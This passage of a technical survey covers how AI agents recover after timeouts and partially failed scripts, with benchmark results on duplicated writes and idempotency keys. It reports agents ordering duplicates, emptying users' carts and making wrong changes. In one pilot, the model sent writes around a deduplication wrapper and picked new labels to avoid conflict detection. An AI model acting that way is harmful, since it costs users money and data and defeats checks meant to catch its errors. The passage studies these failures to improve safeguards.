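| Decision | Retry justified? | First request failed for good | First request still in progress | First request took effect, but the read was stale |
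|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |
| Retry with a different key | No | 1 effect, complete | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Wait or leave it unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved | 1 effect, unresolved |
| Stop and report completion | Not a retry | 0 effects | 1 effect, complete | 1 effect, complete |

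Only the first decision works in all three worlds. Retrying with a different key works in one and stopping works in two, so an agent that did either could pass a single-world test by luck. Waiting can't reveal which world the model is in, because the model gets no further observation here.

Liu and colleagues used this method to test whether models could be distracted by a second, invalid key. The prompts covered four software tasks, such as creating an issue or a release. They identified the original key, stated that the service would merge repeats with that key, and warned that a different key gave no protection. In most versions, one more line mentioned another key. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions depended heavily on that line:

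| Description of the extra key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

The last two descriptions led to no duplicates, but the model completed the work almost twice as often with "Alternative key string". A benchmark that counted only duplicates would not have shown this difference. With "Candidate recovery key", 41 of the 120 possible outcomes were correct and complete, but 11 of those came from unjustified retries in the world where the first request had failed.

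The pattern held with new wording. Luna reused the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the extra line called the other key a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the line used neutral descriptions. "Recovery key" suggests that the key is meant for recovery, so the effect involves the meaning of the words as well as their form. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the original key every time with all of the descriptions in the first set.

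The order of the options also mattered. In a separate experiment without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. Testers who offer a fixed list of options should vary the order.

RetryBench tests a single decision with the models' reasoning turned off, while LIMBO tests whole runs of up to 40 tool calls. In one of RetryBench's additional tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet it duplicated 65% of late commits in LIMBO. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that declines to retry at one point can still retry a few steps later.

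### When the service removes every duplicate

UndoBench tests whether agents can finish a task after a fault. Sah and colleagues run each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and measure recovery only on tasks the agent completed without the fault. This keeps an agent's weakness at a task from counting as poor recovery.

When the harness simply retried after each error, agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 78% of cases if the fault came before the write took effect, but in only 21% if the write took effect and the reply was lost. A benchmark that injects only the first kind of fault would overstate how well blind retries work.

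Attaching keys raised the second figure only to 33%, because just three of the 12 services in the test set supported them. Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to all 12, and the agents produced no duplicates in 960 runs with a lost reply. The agents had completed the matching normal run in 762 of these cases, and they recovered in 741 of those 762, or 97%.

The other 21 runs failed even though no action took effect twice. In 17, the model gave an empty or invalid response before it called any tool. In the other four, the service correctly blocked the duplicate, but the model failed to finish the task.

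Keys on individual calls also didn't help when a fault interrupted a multi-part write. On four such workflows, agents with keys recovered in none of 315 cases. Checking before retrying worked on one of the four, a software deployment where the agent could see that the new version was already running and only had to switch traffic to it. In the other three, the partial work was hidden from the agent, missing from the records it checked, or blocked by a leftover lock file.

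## When a block of code fails halfway

Timeouts come from outside the agent, but an agent that writes code can also interrupt its own work. Suppose a shopping agent writes one script that adds a kettle to the cart, creates a delivery address and places the order. The script crashes on the last step because the agent misspelled a field name, but the kettle is already in the cart and the address already exists. The agent reads the error, corrects the spelling and reruns the whole script. The rerun adds a second kettle and a second copy of the address before placing the order, so the user pays for two kettles.

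Trofimov and Novikov call this "recovery after partial execution". Unlike with a late commit, nothing is still in progress, so the agent would find the first kettle if it checked the cart once before the second run.

Current products also let agents make several tool calls from one script. Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes Python code that calls tools. The results go to the script, and the model sees only the final output. If a tool call goes unanswered for about four minutes, the script gets a timeout error and Claude "typically retries the call". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends the feature for operations that are "safe to retry (idempotent)". Adding a kettle to a cart is not idempotent, because a retry can add a second kettle.

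### Three snapshots of each run

LIMBO and RetryBench create their own faults. Trofimov and Novikov instead looked for crashes in recorded runs of AppWorld, where agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one write. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same writes again.

Some of those repeats were harmless or necessary, so the researchers examined a sample more closely. They extended their search to 1,917 cases and drew 100 at random from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 or 2026. They then replayed each run from its recorded code and saved the databases at three points:

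| Snapshot | When | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the failed block | Empty cart, no new address |
| B | After the failed block | One kettle in the cart, one new address |
| C | End of the run | An order for two kettles, two copies of the address |

If A and B differ, a write took effect before the crash. Comparing the changes from B to C with the task shows whether the agent then did harm, meaning it made a change the task didn't allow. The researchers distinguish duplication, destruction (such as deleting items the user already had in the cart) and wrong changes (such as ordering a product nobody asked for).

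Two language models labeled each case separately, and neither was told which model had produced the run. They agreed in 169 of the 200 cases on whether the agent had done harm. The researchers settled disagreements by consulting the databases, and one researcher reviewed every harmful case. That researcher also labeled 60 of the cases on which the two models had fully agreed, without seeing the models' labels, and reached the same result in 59.

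### How often the recovery did harm

The snapshots confirmed 145 partial executions, and the researchers could judge the outcome of 143. Harm followed in 30 of them: 18 of 61 with the older models and 12 of 82 with the newer ones. Because the older group was much larger in the archive, each of its sampled cases stands for about 14 candidates, compared with about 5 for the newer group. The weighted estimate is therefore

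(14.03 × 18 + 5.14 × 12) / (14.03 × 61 + 5.14 × 82) ≈ 24.6%,

with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

| Model | Harmful recoveries | Duplication | Destruction | Wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 24 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 77 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four other models | 2 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
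| Total | 30 of 143 | 20 | 4 | 6 |

Two thirds of the harmful recoveries were duplications, but gpt-oss-20b mostly did other kinds of harm. In three cases, it emptied a cart that the user had filled before the run. In another, it saved an address with the text of a message where the street should be. In all 30 harmful cases, the harm remained at the end of the run.

The estimate is more representative of AppWorld's archive than of current agents. One setup with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, supplied 77 of the 143 cases, and only nine of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. Without gpt-oss-20b, 19 of the remaining 66 cases, or 29%, were harmful recoveries, so the high rate doesn't depend on that model. But the sample can't show whether newer models in general duplicate less and make more wrong changes.

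Nearly all the confirmed cases involve the shopping app. The researchers could judge another 48 cases but couldn't confirm partial execution in them, and 20 of these led to harm. Fifteen of those 20 followed writes to file, mail or payment apps, which the snapshots covered only partially. The rate of harm could therefore be higher outside shopping. Some of the harm might have happened even without a crash, since an agent can also order the wrong product on its first attempt.

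### What the agent believes about its earlier writes

An experiment with newer models suggests that what an agent is told about a write strongly affects whether it repeats the write. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped GPT-5.5 agents in AppWorld just after a successful database write. A model then continued from the same point with either the true confirmation or a false message that the operation had failed and "no application data was changed".

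In the tasks where the write had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51.25% of continuations after the false message and 3.75% after the true one, though the record was in the database in both cases. A crash is less misleading than the false message, because the error is real and includes no claim that the earlier writes failed. Still, the result shows that a recent model can often repeat a write when its history records the write as failed.

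The true confirmation also raised the share of tasks completed from 38% to 49%, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. After a crash, a harness could similarly list the writes that succeeded next to the error message. A tester could compare agents with and without that list to see how many duplicates come from not knowing what the failed block had done.

### What repeat detectors miss

A monitor can check for repeated actions without interpreting the task. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alarm if the first block after a crash calls a function that the failed block had already called successfully, even with different arguments. The rule covers only functions that create or add something. They also tested a check that compares snapshots and raises an alarm if the run ends with more copies of an object that the failed block created, or a larger quantity of it in the cart.

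| Detector | Alarms that were right | Duplications found | All harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 91% | 75% | 41% |
| Extra copies | 95% | 64% | 35% |

These figures cover 195 cases, 51 of them harmful, and include cases without a confirmed partial execution. The call rule missed 30 of the 51 harmful cases. In 23 of those, the agent had destroyed something or made a wrong change, so there was no duplicate to find. The other seven were duplications that the rule missed because it checks only one block and only the functions that had already succeeded. Among the newer models, where duplications made up only a quarter of the harm, the rule found 15% of harmful cases.

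A broader rule would catch more repeats but also flag more harmless ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* counts every write that an agent sends again after a fault, including harmless ones such as setting an alarm's snooze time to the same value twice. Its count is therefore an upper limit on real duplicates.

To recognize duplicates reliably, software needs information about which calls belong to the same logical operation, meaning the same intended step of the task. That information wouldn't prevent planning errors, such as booking a trip to the wrong city or ordering the wrong kettle. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) leaves planning errors out of its catalog of failures.

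### Letting the model name the operation

The model can identify an operation by giving it a label, such as `add-kettle`, that works as an idempotency key. The software should report a conflict if the model reuses a label with different arguments.

Trofimov and Novikov tested this in a pilot with 17 of their cases. Ten had originally led to harm, according to the first round of labels, and seven had involved a legitimate repeat. They replayed each run up to the crash and let gpt-oss-20b continue for at most 12 blocks. The model called a wrapper function instead of calling the app directly, and the wrapper handled the labels.

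| Setup | Cases | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| Wrapper only records the labels | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Wrapper returns saved results for repeats | 17 | 5 |
| Same, with labels supplied for the failed block's calls | 10 | 4 |
| Same, with the model's labels and all direct writes rejected | 17 | 7 |

Labels didn't detectably reduce harm. At first, the model often bypassed the wrapper. In the third setup, it sent 503 of 823 write requests directly to the apps. Rejecting direct writes stopped this, and the model usually resent rejected calls through the wrapper. But it gave repeated operations new labels, so the wrapper treated them as new work. When the researchers supplied the labels for the failed block, the wrapper reported three conflicts on work that was already complete, and the model avoided all three by choosing a different label.

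The pilot is too small to rule out a benefit, since each difference comes from one or two cases. It also used one small model and one prompt, and a second labeling model agreed with the first on only 11 of the 16 cases it checked. The models in LIMBO used keys well, but they were stronger and were usually repeating a single call. An agent that rewrites a whole script has to recognize which new calls correspond to old ones.

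Mohammadi and colleagues' study of crashes suggests that the problem extends beyond this pilot. According to Trofimov and Novikov, Mohammadi's team found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries and recommended that the software running the agent assign the keys.

### Recognizing the operation from the call

Software can instead compute the identifier from the call's content, as UndoBench does, so the model can't omit it. The designer has to decide which parts of the call to use. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, a payment service uses only the user and product identifiers. If it used the whole request, a changed technical header would make a retry look like a new purchase, and the customer would pay twice.

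Other designs also limit how long a repeated call counts as a duplicate. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen input fields and by default returns the first call's result for any repeat within 24 hours. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time period, so a retry that falls just after a period ends gets a new key, even if it comes only a second after the original.

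Trofimov and Novikov checked how well content would have worked on their 30 harmful recoveries. They searched each run for an earlier successful call to the same function with matching arguments, using three definitions of a match:

| What has to match | Harmful writes matched (of 132) | Recoveries with every harmful write matched (of 30) | Required writes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except login details | 100 | 14 | 250 |
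| Same, ignoring six optional settings | 104 | 16 | 254 |
| Only the target, quantities and amounts | 118 | 18 | 254 |

The strictest definition matched 85% of the duplicated writes. The loosest also caught gpt-oss-20b's renamed copies of one address, but it could treat different addresses as the same. Six recoveries made a wrong change, and no definition fully covered any of them, because the wrong order or record was the first of its kind. The counts are upper limits, since an agent whose repeat fails may change the arguments and try again.

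A system that suppressed every matched write would have blocked about 250 that were necessary for the task, which is its main drawback (last column). These writes were all calls to two shopping cart functions. They occurred in 30 cases, 23 of which had no harm to prevent.

### Why a necessary repeat looks like a duplicate

Two versions of the kettle example show why the cart causes this problem. In both, the user wants one kettle, and the agent makes the same call to add one to the cart twice.

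| Step | After a crash | After a rejected order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds a kettle; the cart has one | The agent adds a kettle; the cart has one |
| 2 | The script crashes | The shop rejects the order, and the agent clears the cart |
| 3 | The agent adds a kettle; the cart has two | The agent adds a kettle; the cart has one |
| Right response to the second addition | Suppress it | Carry it out |

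A content key can't distinguish the two repeated additions because their arguments are identical. If the software suppresses both, the first run ends correctly with one kettle. In the second run, the cart is empty but the agent gets the saved message that the kettle is in it, so its next order fails or leaves out the kettle. A shorter time limit wouldn't help, since either repeat may come seconds after the original.

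The cart's contents do distinguish the two runs. Before the second addition, the cart has one kettle in the first run and none in the second. Software could therefore check the cart before adding a kettle. Alternatively, the shop could offer a function that sets the number of kettles to one, which is safe to repeat.

An idempotent call can still do harm. AppWorld's cart function has an option to clear the cart before adding a product. If an agent uses this option to add a kettle again, the cart ends up with only one kettle, but it loses anything else the user had in it. Three of the harmful writes in the sample did this.

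Another approach is to hold back the writes in a block until the whole block succeeds. Trofimov and Novikov mention this option but didn't test it. It would prevent the duplicate kettle if the script crashed before the shop received anything. It works less well when a later step needs the result of an earlier write, such as the number of a new order. A crash can also happen while the software is releasing the writes. The agent could also undo the first block's writes, but it must know which ones took effect, and careless deletions were among the harms in the sample.

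Duplicate protection alone doesn't provide that knowledge. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, removing the step that queries the service about what happened left uncertain outcomes unresolved, even though actions kept stable identifiers.

A benchmark can test for both mistakes by including both kettle runs, each with an unrelated item already in the user's cart. In each run, the agent should order exactly one kettle and leave the other item in the cart. An agent that always adds the kettle again will buy two after the crash, one that never adds it again will buy none after the rejected order, and one that clears the whole cart will remove the user's item.
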